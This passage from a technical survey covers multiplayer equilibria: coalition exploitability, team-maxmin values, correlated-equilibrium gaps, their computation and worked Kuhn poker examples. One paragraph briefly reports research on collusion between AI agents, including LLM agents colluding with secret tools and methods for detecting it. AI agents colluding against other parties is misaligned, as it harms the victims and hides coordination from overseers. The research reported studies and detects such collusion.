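MacQueen and Wright also describe a game, Offense-Defense, in which a player is needlessly vulnerable. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. An attack on player 0 takes β (unrelated to the β in Kuhn poker) if player 0 is relaxing, and nothing if player 0 is defending. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and the same applies with players 1 and 2 swapped.

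Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. All three get 0, and this is an equilibrium. Player 0 would gain nothing by defending because no one is attacking it. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, player 1 would take β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, neither loses anything to the other, each gains β, and player 0 loses 2β. Player 0's vulnerability is therefore 2β in a profile with a NashConv of zero.

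Player 0 could have avoided the risk by defending. The profile in which player 0 defends and the others attack each other is also an equilibrium with the same payoffs, and in it player 0's vulnerability is zero. But self-play gives a program no incentive to defend, because relaxing and defending earn the same payoff as long as its training opponents attack each other.

Offense-Defense is a polymatrix game because all its payoffs come from separate two-player zero-sum games between pairs of players. This structure alone therefore does not protect a player. However, MacQueen and Wright prove limits on vulnerability for polymatrix games that meet a further condition.

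### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

One response is to require more than a Nash equilibrium. Robert Aumann proposed the strong equilibrium in 1959, a profile in which no group of players can change their strategies together so that every member gains. In Offense-Defense, this rules out the equilibrium in which player 0 relaxes, because players 1 and 2 can both gain by attacking player 0. The equilibrium in which player 0 defends is strong, because players 1 and 2 can then only take from each other, and player 0 can never get more than 0.

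However, many games have no strong equilibrium. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its version, the players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who cooperates would always gain by defecting alone. If both defect, both would gain by switching to cooperation together. So in every profile, either one player or the pair would gain by deviating.

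The odd-one-out game has no strong equilibrium either. When everyone chooses heads, any two players can switch to tails and win 1 each from the third. When everyone tosses a coin, any two can switch to heads and win 0.5 each on average. The game's only other equilibrium, in which everyone chooses tails, fails for the same reason as all-heads.

In 1987, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a weaker requirement, the coalition-proof equilibrium, which disregards agreements that the members themselves would want to break. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it, because two players who agreed to cooperate would each then prefer to defect. But in the odd-one-out game, the players would keep such agreements. If two players have switched from heads to tails, neither can gain by switching back, since the third player would then be matched and the partner would pay instead. The pairs'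 agreement in the coin-tossing case is equally stable, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that a three-player game may lack one even if a mediator can coordinate everyone's play.

Since perfect stability may be out of reach, Liu and colleagues measure how far a profile falls short of it. Their coalition exploitability is the largest average gain per member that any group of players $S$ could achieve by changing together:

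$$\max_{S} \max_{a_S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \big[ u_i(a_S, \sigma_{-S}) - u_i(\sigma) \big]$$

where $a_S$ is a joint action for the group and $\sigma_{-S}$ is the play of everyone outside it. Because the measure uses an average, it also counts deviations that hurt some members, on the assumption that the group can share its winnings. A single player counts as a group of one, so a profile's coalition exploitability is never below its largest individual gain.

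In the odd-one-out game, coalition exploitability is 1 when everyone chooses heads, 0.75 when everyone chooses heads three-quarters of the time, and 0.5 when everyone tosses a coin. No profile has less than 0.5. Any two players can win at least 1 between them from the third by both choosing the side the third is less likely to choose. The game is zero-sum and each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' current winnings add up to zero. At least one pair is therefore winning nothing or losing, and could gain at least 1 by switching, or 0.5 per member.

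Reducing what groups can gain by deviating can mean allowing individuals to gain something by deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, standard learning algorithms reach mutual defection, where no player can gain alone but the pair could gain 0.4 each by cooperating. In the profile with the lowest coalition exploitability, one player cooperates and the other defects, and a fair draw decides which player does which. A player could then gain 0.1 by always defecting, and the pair could gain 0.1 each by both cooperating. The players' total payoff is 1, compared with 0.4 under mutual defection.

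In experiments with random polymatrix games, Liu and colleagues found that the coalition exploitability of standard learning algorithms grew with the size of the game, even when they counted only coalitions of one or two players. These algorithms reduce what individuals can gain by deviating but don't limit what pairs can gain. Minimising coalition exploitability directly is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all games unless P = NP. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose is efficient only when the pattern of who affects whom is sparse enough.

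Coalition exploitability measures what the members of a group gain, while recent work on collusion between AI agents also considers who loses. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023. A profile is weakly collusive, relative to a baseline, if every colluder does better than in the baseline and every victim does worse. Strong collusion also requires both profiles to be Nash equilibria, as *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) explains, so its victims do worse even though NashConv is zero in both. The transfer from player 1 to player 3 in Kuhn poker is close to strong collusion, but player 2, who causes the transfer, gains nothing from it. It would meet the definition if player 3 gave player 2 some of the chips. *Voluntary Collusion* tests only for weak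 collusion, to avoid assuming that the agents are rational.

### Computing what a coalition can do

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, look at the problem from the coalition's side. Several players with the same payoff face a single adversary and have to randomise independently. They choose the strategies that give the team the best worst case. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, summarises their result: such a profile always exists, it forms part of a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays the team more. If players 2 and 3 are the team in the odd-one-out game, their team-maxmin payoff is 0, the figure derived above. A shared signal would raise it to 1.

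*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) compares how hard it is to compute the two sides of the inequality above. The maxmin value, which is what a player can guarantee, is easy to compute. Opponents who choose after seeing the player's strategy don't need to randomise, so one can treat them as a single opponent and solve the resulting two-player zero-sum game efficiently by linear programming.

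The minmax value, the level to which independent opponents can hold a player, is much harder to compute because linear programming cannot handle the product $qr$ in the calculation above. With three players, this value can even be irrational. Hansen and colleagues give a game with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 in which it is $6 - 4\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.34.

Even approximating the minmax value can be NP-hard. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* for three-player games with $n$ actions each, when the estimate must be within $3/n^2$ of the true value. Hansen and colleagues strengthened this to $1/n^{\varepsilon}$ for any constant $\varepsilon$ above zero, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1, so the problem remains hard even when the allowed error shrinks very slowly as the game grows. For a fixed error such as 0.01, they give an algorithm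 whose running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

These results concern games written out as a table of joint actions, where the worst case for one fixed strategy is easy to find by checking every combination of the opponents' actions. Poker is harder because each partner holds cards that the other cannot see. A single player can compute a best response by working backwards from the end of the game, because at every decision they remember all they have seen and done. Two partners cannot settle their decisions one at a time in this way, because the right action for each depends on what the other would do with each possible hand.

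Celli and Gatti showed in 2018 that even finding a team's best response to one fixed opposing strategy is hard in games of this kind. In two-player poker, that calculation certifies a strategy. With three players, it may therefore be impossible to certify a strategy against a colluding pair in a reasonable time. If the partners can secretly show each other their cards, the calculation becomes an ordinary single-player problem again, although the victim can then lose more.

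Zhang, An and Černý study teams that agree on a joint plan before the game but cannot communicate during it, such as two poker players colluding against a third. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that, for teams that cannot coordinate at all, finding an exact equilibrium against a single adversary is complete for CLS, a class of search problems with no known fast general method.

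### How realistic is the worst case?

A common reply is that worst-case coalitions are too pessimistic, because opponents have interests of their own. For example, a driver can guard against other drivers crashing on purpose only by staying at home. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who maximizes their own payoff also does the player the most harm, but in other games, opponents may have to lower their own payoffs to cause that much harm.

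Planning for the worst case can also reduce a player's payoff. In MacQueen and Wright's coordination game, a player can guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing *a* and *b* equally often. But if both players do this, they average 0.5 each, when they could get 1 each by settling on the same action.

A coalition also doesn't necessarily act like a single opponent. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team Games* (2025) points out that the usual models give all team members the same payoff, whereas real partners may want different things. A game's rules may also make it hard for members to coordinate. Facebook AI notes that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate and collude, and gives this as a reason Pluribus's approach might work less well in other settings.

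This reply is stronger in some games than in others. In a three-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses goes to the other two, so an attack always benefits the coalition as a whole. In the odd-one-out game and in Offense-Defense, it benefits each attacker separately, and neither would gain by backing out, so the attackers don't need to trust each other. Players can also lose without any conspiracy, either because they learned different equilibria or because their opponents are copies of one AI model and change in the same way at the same time.

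MacQueen and Wright's definition allows assumptions between these extremes, because the set $S'_{-i}$ need not include every strategy. They suggest, for example, limiting it to strategies that opponents could have learned through self-play. How much this helps depends on the game. In three-player Kuhn poker, if the opponents use only strategies from the family that Szafron and colleagues found, player 2's vulnerability is at most 1/96 of a chip per hand, and a careful choice of strategy reduces it to zero. In the odd-one-out game, limiting the opponents to equilibrium strategies does not protect a player who always chooses tails, because the set still includes two opponents who always choose heads.

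## What do correlated-equilibrium gaps measure, and what is lost without the mediator?

Best-response gains, NashConv and vulnerability all describe players who randomise independently. But when programs learn by playing against each other, their choices often become correlated, so one player's action carries information about another's. Researchers assess such play by its gap from a correlated equilibrium (CE) or a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Both gaps describe the joint behaviour of all the players, but an agent can do much worse once it leaves the group it trained with.

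### The mediator

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a game about traffic lights. Two drivers reach a junction at the same time, and each can go or wait. A driver who goes alone gets 1 and a driver who waits gets 0, but if both go, they crash and lose 10 each. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time, they occasionally crash, and each averages 0.

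A traffic light can do better by tossing a coin each time to decide which driver gets green and which gets red. Each driver averages 0.5, and neither has a reason to disobey, because waiting on green would give up 1 and going on red would lose 10.

The traffic light is an example of a mediator, a trusted person or device that draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player their own part. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 as a distribution that players have no incentive to disobey. If $\mu(a)$ is the probability that the mediator draws the joint action $a$, then $\mu$ is a CE if, for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

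$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le 0$$

In a CCE, a player has to decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. Anyone who opts out must commit to one fixed action $a_i'$, so the condition is weaker:

$$\sum_{a} \mu(a)\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \le 0$$

Adding up the CE inequalities for all the recommendations a player might hear gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is also a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE in which the recommendations are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from their own.

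Both conditions are linear in $\mu$, so any average of two CEs is another CE. The coin-tossing traffic light, for example, is the average of the two equilibria in which one driver always goes. Linearity also lets linear programming find a CE in polynomial time when the game is small enough to write out as a table.

### From equilibria to gaps

Marris and colleagues measure the distance from each kind of equilibrium by adding up what the players could gain from the deviations it rules out:

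$$\text{CCEGap}(\mu) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{a_i'} \sum_a \mu(a)\big(u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big)\Big]_+$$

$$\text{CEGap}(\mu) = \sum_i \sum_{a_i} \max_{a_i'} \sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\big(u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big)$$

The $+$ in the first formula means that negative gains count as zero. A gain can be negative because a player who opts out loses the information that the recommendations give about the other players' actions. At the traffic light, always waiting is the best fixed action, and it earns 0.5 less than obeying. If the players randomise independently, the recommendations contain no such information, and both gaps equal NashConv.

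A distribution can have a CCE gap of zero and a large CE gap. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the three actions with equal probability and tells both players to choose it, so every round is a tie. A player who opts out and always chooses the same action still breaks even on average, because the opponent plays each action equally often. The CCE gap is therefore 0. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has also heard "rock", and can win 1 by choosing paper.

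This example also separates two definitions of an approximate CE, which Marris and colleagues set out in an appendix. One limits what a player can gain after hearing a particular recommendation. The other limits that gain multiplied by the probability of the recommendation. Marris and colleagues use the second because it is easier to compute with.

| Measure for the matching pairs | Value |
|---|---|
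| CCE gap | 0 |
| Smallest ε, given that a player has heard a recommendation | 1 |
| Smallest ε, weighted by the recommendation's probability | 1/3 |
| CE gap, summed over recommendations and players | 2 |

The definitions give the same exact equilibria but can differ greatly on approximate ones. Under the unweighted definition, a recommendation made once in a million rounds can determine the whole score. The weighted definition can be too lenient in games with many strategies. If a player chooses uniformly among a million strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing any one strategy gains at most a millionth, however badly the player is doing overall. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, call this kind of guarantee "in a certain sense vacuous" for such games. The CE gap avoids both problems because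 it weights each gain by its probability and adds up the weighted gains.

### Why learning leads to correlated play

These gaps are closely related to regret. External regret compares a player's past results with what one fixed action would have earned. Swap regret compares them with what the player would have earned under a rule that assigns a replacement to every action, such as playing paper whenever they had chosen rock.

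Suppose the players have played $T$ rounds, using the profile $\sigma^t$ in round $t$. Let $\mu^T$ be the record of joint play, which gives each joint action its average probability over those rounds. For any replacement rule $\phi$,

$$\sum_a \mu^T(a)\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\phi(\sigma_i^t), \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\big]$$

The left-hand side is what player $i$ would gain by applying the rule to recommendations drawn from the record. The right-hand side is the player's average regret for not having used the rule. The CCE gap of the record is therefore the sum of the players' average external regrets, counting negative ones as zero, and its CE gap is the sum of their average swap regrets. The record approaches the set of CCEs if every player's average external regret goes to zero, and the set of CEs if every player's average swap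 regret does.

The matching pairs could arise if two players both choose rock in the first round, paper in the second and scissors in the third, and keep repeating this cycle. Neither has any external regret, since every fixed action would also have broken even. But each has a swap regret of 1 per round, because a player who replaced each action with the one that beats it would have won every round.

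MacQueen and Wright point out that the shared history of play can take the place of a trusted mediator, because the players' strategies change together as they learn from the same games. But low external regret does not determine which CCE they approach. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that every CCE can emerge from some combination of learning policies, even when the policies must meet a stricter requirement than low external regret, in which the benchmark can change over time.

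In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) propose regret as the standard for multiplayer agents, in place of maximin or Nash equilibrium strategies. They call a player "hindsight rational" if no deviation in a chosen set would have improved the player's average result. This property concerns the games the player actually played and does not require the other players to be rational. However, it describes a learner's past results, so it does not show how one of the learner's strategies would perform if frozen and used elsewhere.

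### What happens without the mediator

To use one player's part of a correlated distribution alone, one has to extract the player's marginal strategy, which chooses each action as often as the mediator recommends it but independently of everyone else. At the traffic light, each driver's marginal strategy is to go half the time. If the light fails and both drivers keep to these strategies, they crash a quarter of the time, and each averages

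$$\tfrac14(-10) + \tfrac14(1) + \tfrac12(0) = -2.25$$

Either driver could get 0 by always waiting, so each has a best-response gain of 2.25, and NashConv is 4.5.

| How the drivers play | Average payoffs | CE gap |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic light decides by a fair coin toss | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| One always goes, the other always waits | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Each goes with probability 1/11, independently | 0 and 0 | 0 |
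| Each goes with probability 1/2, independently | −2.25 and −2.25 | 4.5 |

In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the uniform distribution over matching pairs has a CE gap of 2, but its marginals have a NashConv of 0 because each player chooses the three actions equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy. The CE gap of a joint distribution can therefore be much smaller or much larger than the NashConv of its marginals.

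For two players, there is an exact relationship. A player who commits to a fixed action earns the same average against the opponent's marginal strategy as against the opponent's half of the joint distribution. The only difference is in what the players earn if they don't deviate. Provided that negative gains keep their sign, this gives

$$\text{NashConv of the marginals} = \text{CCE gap} + \text{fall in total payoff without the mediator}$$

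At the traffic light, each driver's gain from opting out is −0.5, so the gap summed over both drivers is −1. Without the light, if each driver randomizes independently with the same marginals, their total payoff falls by 5.5, from 1 to −4.5, and their gains from deviating sum to 4.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, the total payoff is always zero, so removing the mediator can't reduce it, and the marginals of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium, as CFR's average strategies do.

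Three-player zero-sum games don't generally have this protection. In the odd-one-out game, suppose that a public signal tells everyone to choose heads three-quarters of the time and tails otherwise. Nobody gains by disobeying, since they would become the odd one out, so the CE gap is 0. Without the signal, each player independently chooses heads three-quarters of the time, and NashConv is 0.75 because a player who considers switching faces two opponents who no longer always match each other. MacQueen and Wright show that constant-sum polymatrix games are an exception, since the marginals of a CCE always form a Nash equilibrium in those games.

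A small CE or CCE gap therefore certifies a joint distribution together with the signal that coordinates it, but not an agent playing alone. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, remarks that it is unclear how anyone should use a correlated equilibrium without a way to correlate the players' actions. Marris and colleagues add that even a mediator is not quite enough, because the players must also agree on which distribution it will draw from. Real traffic lights avoid this problem because they are part of the environment and all drivers know how they work. An agent that learned in self-play normally has no such signal when it meets strangers. It may become coordinated again if it keeps learning with them, but the gap measured in training does not measure what it will lose in the meantime.

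### A CCE can recommend bad actions

A CCE has another weakness even when the mediator is present. It can recommend a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Gibson gives an example in which only the row player's payoff varies:

| Row player's payoff | Column player chooses a | Column player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
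| C | −1 | 1 |

C always gives the row player 1 less than B. Suppose the mediator recommends (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time and (C, b) a quarter of the time. The row player then averages 1.25 by following the recommendations. Always choosing B would average only 1, and always choosing A or C would average less, so the row player cannot gain by opting out and the distribution is a CCE. The information in the other recommendations makes up for the loss from playing C when told to.

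A CE cannot contain such advice, because a player who hears "C" would switch to B. The CE gap here is 0.25. The loss is larger without the mediator. If both players use their marginal strategies, the row player still chooses C a quarter of the time but no longer benefits from the correlation. The row player's average payoff falls to 0.5, while always choosing B would still earn 1.

Semicoarse correlated equilibria satisfy stricter conditions than CCEs, but players can still choose dominated actions in them. In an example from *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), one action's payoff is always 0.2 lower than another's, yet both players choose the worse action a fifth of the time.

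A zero CCE gap allows these examples, but learning algorithms may not produce them. Gibson proves that common regret-minimising algorithms eventually stop playing strictly dominated strategies in games written as tables. Under certain conditions, CFR does the same in game trees. This also holds for strategies that become dominated only after other dominated strategies are removed. The result is one reason CFR might produce good multiplayer poker strategies even without reaching a Nash equilibrium. But it follows from how the algorithms work, so a low CCE gap alone does not rule out dominated strategies.

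### Games with several moves

In a game tree, a mediator can give recommendations at different times, and players can have different opportunities to deviate. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, compare the main variants:

| Equilibrium | What the mediator recommends | When a player can deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form CE (NFCE) | A whole strategy before the game | After seeing the whole strategy |
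| Extensive-form CE (EFCE) | An action at each decision point, when play reaches it | After seeing that action |
| Extensive-form CCE (EFCCE) | An action at each decision point, when play reaches it | On reaching a decision point, before seeing the action |
| Normal-form CCE (NFCCE) | A whole strategy before the game | Before seeing anything |

Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, every NFCE is an EFCE, every EFCE is an EFCCE, and every EFCCE is an NFCCE, so each concept is less strict than the one before it. Of the four correlated concepts, the NFCE is the hardest to satisfy because a player sees the full list of recommendations at the start. That list may reveal what the other players will do, which gives the player more ways to profit from deviating. In an EFCE, the mediator holds back later recommendations until they are needed.

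An agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE) only rules out profitable changes at a single decision point, as if a different agent made each decision. The agent-form gap can therefore miss obvious mistakes. In a one-player example that Morrill and colleagues take from earlier work, the player has to choose "in" twice to receive 1, and choosing "out" either time ends the game with 0. If the recommendations are "out" and "out", changing just one of them still gives 0, so the agent-form gap is 0. The player's best-response gain is 1, because a best response can change both.

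Other variants miss different mistakes. In another of their examples, two people are going to one of two events and get nothing unless they attend the same one. The first person can also upgrade both seats for free, which adds 1 to each person's payoff if they meet. The mediator recommends no upgrade and then sends both to the same event, chosen by a coin toss. The first person averages 1.5 and could get 2.5 by upgrading and then following the mediator to the event. Most AI researchers define EFCE so that a player who has disobeyed once must follow a fixed plan from then on, which excludes this deviation. With a fixed plan, the first person would meet the other only half the time and average at most 1.5, so the EFCE gap is 0. An AFCE would rule out this recommendation.

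Cheval and colleagues classify every EFCE as an AFCE, which this example seems to contradict. The disagreement comes from how the EFCE is defined. Bernhard von Stengel, who introduced the EFCE with Françoise Forges, told Morrill and colleagues that players were meant to keep receiving recommendations after disobeying.

Morrill and colleagues show that CFR removes regret for deviations in which a player steers towards one decision point, changes the action there and follows the recommendations everywhere else. They also built a game in which removing this regret is not enough for an EFCCE. The game is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they match, and player 1 privately predicts after moving whether player 2 has chosen rock. A correct prediction of "rock" earns a bonus $b$, and a correct prediction of "not rock" earns $b/3$.

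If learning settles into the usual cycle for this game, the players never match and the six other combinations are equally common. Player 2 then chooses rock a third of the time overall, so predicting "rock" has a higher average payoff than predicting "not rock", $b/3$ compared with $2b/9$. But when player 1 has chosen rock, player 2 never has, so "not rock" would always be correct. Using this information would raise player 1's average payoff by $b/9$. CFR does not use it because it calculates the value of each prediction as if player 1 had always chosen rock, and player 2's choices would then still be evenly spread. In the experiments, the gaps to an EFCCE and to a coarse AFCE stopped falling as training continued.

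Morrill and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium concept that is practical to compute includes all the others. A gap for a game tree is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it specifies which deviations it covers.

### JPSRO and the case for reporting payoffs

Marris and colleagues use the CE and CCE gaps in Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles (JPSRO), a training method that builds a collection of strategies for each player. In each iteration, the algorithm estimates the payoffs for every combination of strategies found so far, chooses a joint distribution over these combinations, and adds new strategies that are best responses to that distribution.

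In the CCE version, each player computes one best response per iteration, to the distribution of the others' strategies. The CE version computes a separate best response for each strategy the mediator might recommend. If no best response gains anything, the distribution is an equilibrium of the full game. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many deterministic strategies, but it can take exponential time in the worst case.

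Marris and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the joint distribution, with exact best responses and a limit of six hours per run:

- **Three-player Kuhn poker.** Several methods reached a CCE to within numerical accuracy. Some methods designed for two-player zero-sum games also found strategies that could support an equilibrium.
- **Trade Comm.** Two players each hold an item that the other cannot see, send each other one message, and then each propose a trade. Both get 1 if the proposals are compatible and 0 otherwise. With three items, all the methods that chose an exact CCE reached the highest possible payoff. An approximate version fell short, and most older methods made no progress.
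- **Sheriff.** A smuggler negotiates a bribe with a sheriff, who decides whether to search the cargo. The best NFCCE, measured by total payoff, gives the smuggler 13.64 and the sheriff 2. The best NFCE gives them only 0.82 and 0. JPSRO found both, but one method in the CCE version settled on an equilibrium with a lower total payoff.

Marris and colleagues report the players' payoffs beside the gaps because reaching an equilibrium does not imply a high payoff. In Trade Comm, for example, two players could send meaningless messages and ignore the ones they receive. Neither would gain by being the only one to listen or to send informative messages, so the gap can be zero even though most trades fail.

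As in Sheriff, a stricter equilibrium can also have much lower payoffs. The NFCCE's higher payoffs depend on players committing to the mediator's plan before they see their recommendations. If they can back out after seeing them, the plan may no longer be an equilibrium. Which result is more relevant depends on whether the real players could make that commitment, which can't be determined from the gap or the payoff.

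### Finding a correlated equilibrium in a large game

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria mainly in games that fit in a table. In a game tree, a player with 100 two-way decisions has $2^{100}$ pure strategies, more than $10^{30}$. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) notes that with $N$ strategies, the classical algorithms have a total swap regret of about $\sqrt{TN \log N}$ after $T$ rounds, so the average per round becomes small only when $T$ is much larger than $N$. Each round also takes time that grows with $N$.

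Newer algorithms by Peng and Rubinstein and by Dagan and colleagues avoid this dependence on the number of strategies, but their average swap regret falls only as $1/\log T$, so halving it requires squaring the number of rounds $T$. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in some game trees, a learner needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee a swap regret that is small relative to the size of the game. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes all its moves in advance.

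This result rules out fast learning against arbitrary opponents, but it doesn't rule out computing a CE in some other way. Anagnostides and colleagues show that for certain two-player games in which strategies are points in a high-dimensional cube, finding even an approximate CE is PPAD-hard if the answer has to be a reasonably short list of joint strategies. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for its hardest members.

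In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) of a game tree is in PPAD. Their method starts from a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, reduces the number of joint strategies to at most about the square of the number of endings in the tree, and recalculates their probabilities so that no player gains by deviating. If the equilibrium must use about this few joint strategies, finding one is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm exists without this limit.

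Finding the best NFCE, the one with the highest total payoff, is harder still. Cheval and colleagues (2025) show that deciding whether an NFCE can exceed a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof uses games in which every best NFCE has to mix exponentially many joint strategies. The same question is probably easier for Nash equilibria, whereas in games written as tables it is easier for correlated equilibria.

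The weaker variants are more practical. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes that one can find an EFCE in polynomial time, either directly or by having players minimize a suitable kind of regret. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for a stricter type, the linear correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by applying a linear transformation to their strategy. Researchers can therefore efficiently reduce the gaps for these restricted deviations in large games, but a player who could use any replacement rule might still gain by deviating.

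## How are these gaps computed, and in how large a game?

Checking how close a profile is to a Nash equilibrium takes one best-response calculation per player, which a computer can do quickly in a small game. Finding a profile that is close to one is much harder. In games as large as full multiplayer poker, even the check takes too much computation, so researchers rely on estimates that can make a profile look closer to equilibrium than it is.

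### Checking a profile

Fixing the other players' strategies leaves a single-player problem, however many opponents there are, and the calculation works backwards from the end of the game. It relies on perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done. At each information set $I$, it scores every action $a$ by

$$V_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, v_i(h,a)$$

and keeps the action with the highest score. The sum covers every position $h$ that the player cannot tell apart. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to $h$, and $v_i(h,a)$ is the player's average payoff after action $a$, assuming the best actions already found for later decisions.

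Take three-player Kuhn poker with cards numbered 1 to 4. Player 1 holds the 3 and checks, player 2 bets, and player 3 folds, so player 1 has to call or fold. Suppose that player 2 always bets with the 4, bets a quarter of the time with the 1, and never bets with the 2. Player 3 calls with the 4 and folds everything else. All deals are equally likely, so only the opponents' choices affect the weights:

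| Player 2's card | Player 3's card | Weight | Payoff if player 1 calls | Payoff if player 1 folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | +3 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 × 0 = 0 | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −2 | −1 |

The weighted totals are −3.25 for calling and −2.25 for folding, so player 1 should fold. Calling would be better if player 2 bet more than half the time with the 1. Player 3's fold also matters because it rules out the deal in the second row. Player 1's own earlier choices do not affect the weights. With perfect recall, those choices are the same in every row, so including their probability would multiply all the rows by the same number.

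The calculation then moves back to player 1's first decision with the 3 and uses this result to compare checking with betting. Continuing back to the start of the game gives player 1's best-response payoff, and subtracting player 1's current payoff gives the gain. Repeating this for the other two players gives the gains needed to compute NashConv and find the largest gain.

Linear programming can also compute a player's best response to fixed opponents. In the sequence form of the game, the program has one variable for each sequence of the player's own actions, equal to the probability that the player's choices allow that sequence. The constraints require the variables for the actions available at each decision to sum to the variable for the sequence leading to it. The player's payoff is linear in these variables because the opponents are fixed. Ganzfried notes that three-player Kuhn poker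 with $d$ cards has $4d$ information sets and $8d$ action sequences per player. With five cards, each player has 40 sequences, compared with $2^{20}$ complete plans, or just over a million.

If a neural network plays the game, researchers first have to turn its policy into a table of action probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a model of the game they play, describes this procedure for two-player games. Researchers record the network's output at every information set, then compute best responses in the real game, using its true chance probabilities. A best response computed in the learned model could miss a weakness that exists only in the real game.

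The time an exact check takes grows quickly with the number of players. Li and Huang timed it on Kuhn poker with one more card than there are players. It took about 0.003 seconds for three players, 0.05 for four, just over a second for five and between 24 and 32 seconds for six. From three to six players, the number of possible deals rises from 24 to 5,040 and the number of ways the betting can go from 13 to 193. The game tree therefore grows from 312 endings to 972,720, and the check has to cover them for six players instead of three. Checking still took much less time than refining one player's strategy in a single part of the six-player game, which took a median of about 170 minutes.

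### Finding an equilibrium

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Ganzfried notes that the problem is PPAD-hard for multiplayer and non-zero-sum games, whether they are represented as payoff tables or game trees, whereas two-player zero-sum games can be solved in polynomial time.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not remove the difficulty. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2015 that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with many players. This holds even for polymatrix games with two actions per player. (Polymatrix games whose payoffs sum to a constant are easier, and MacQueen and Wright note that efficient algorithms exist for them.)

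These are worst-case results, so a particular game may be much easier. But exact methods can fail even on very small games. According to Ganzfried, one recent solver solved three-player Kuhn poker with four cards in 1.1 seconds but failed to solve the five-card version in eight hours. Of the algorithms in Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, only one solved the four-card version, in 2.5 minutes. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve the five-card version.

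### Reducing the gap directly

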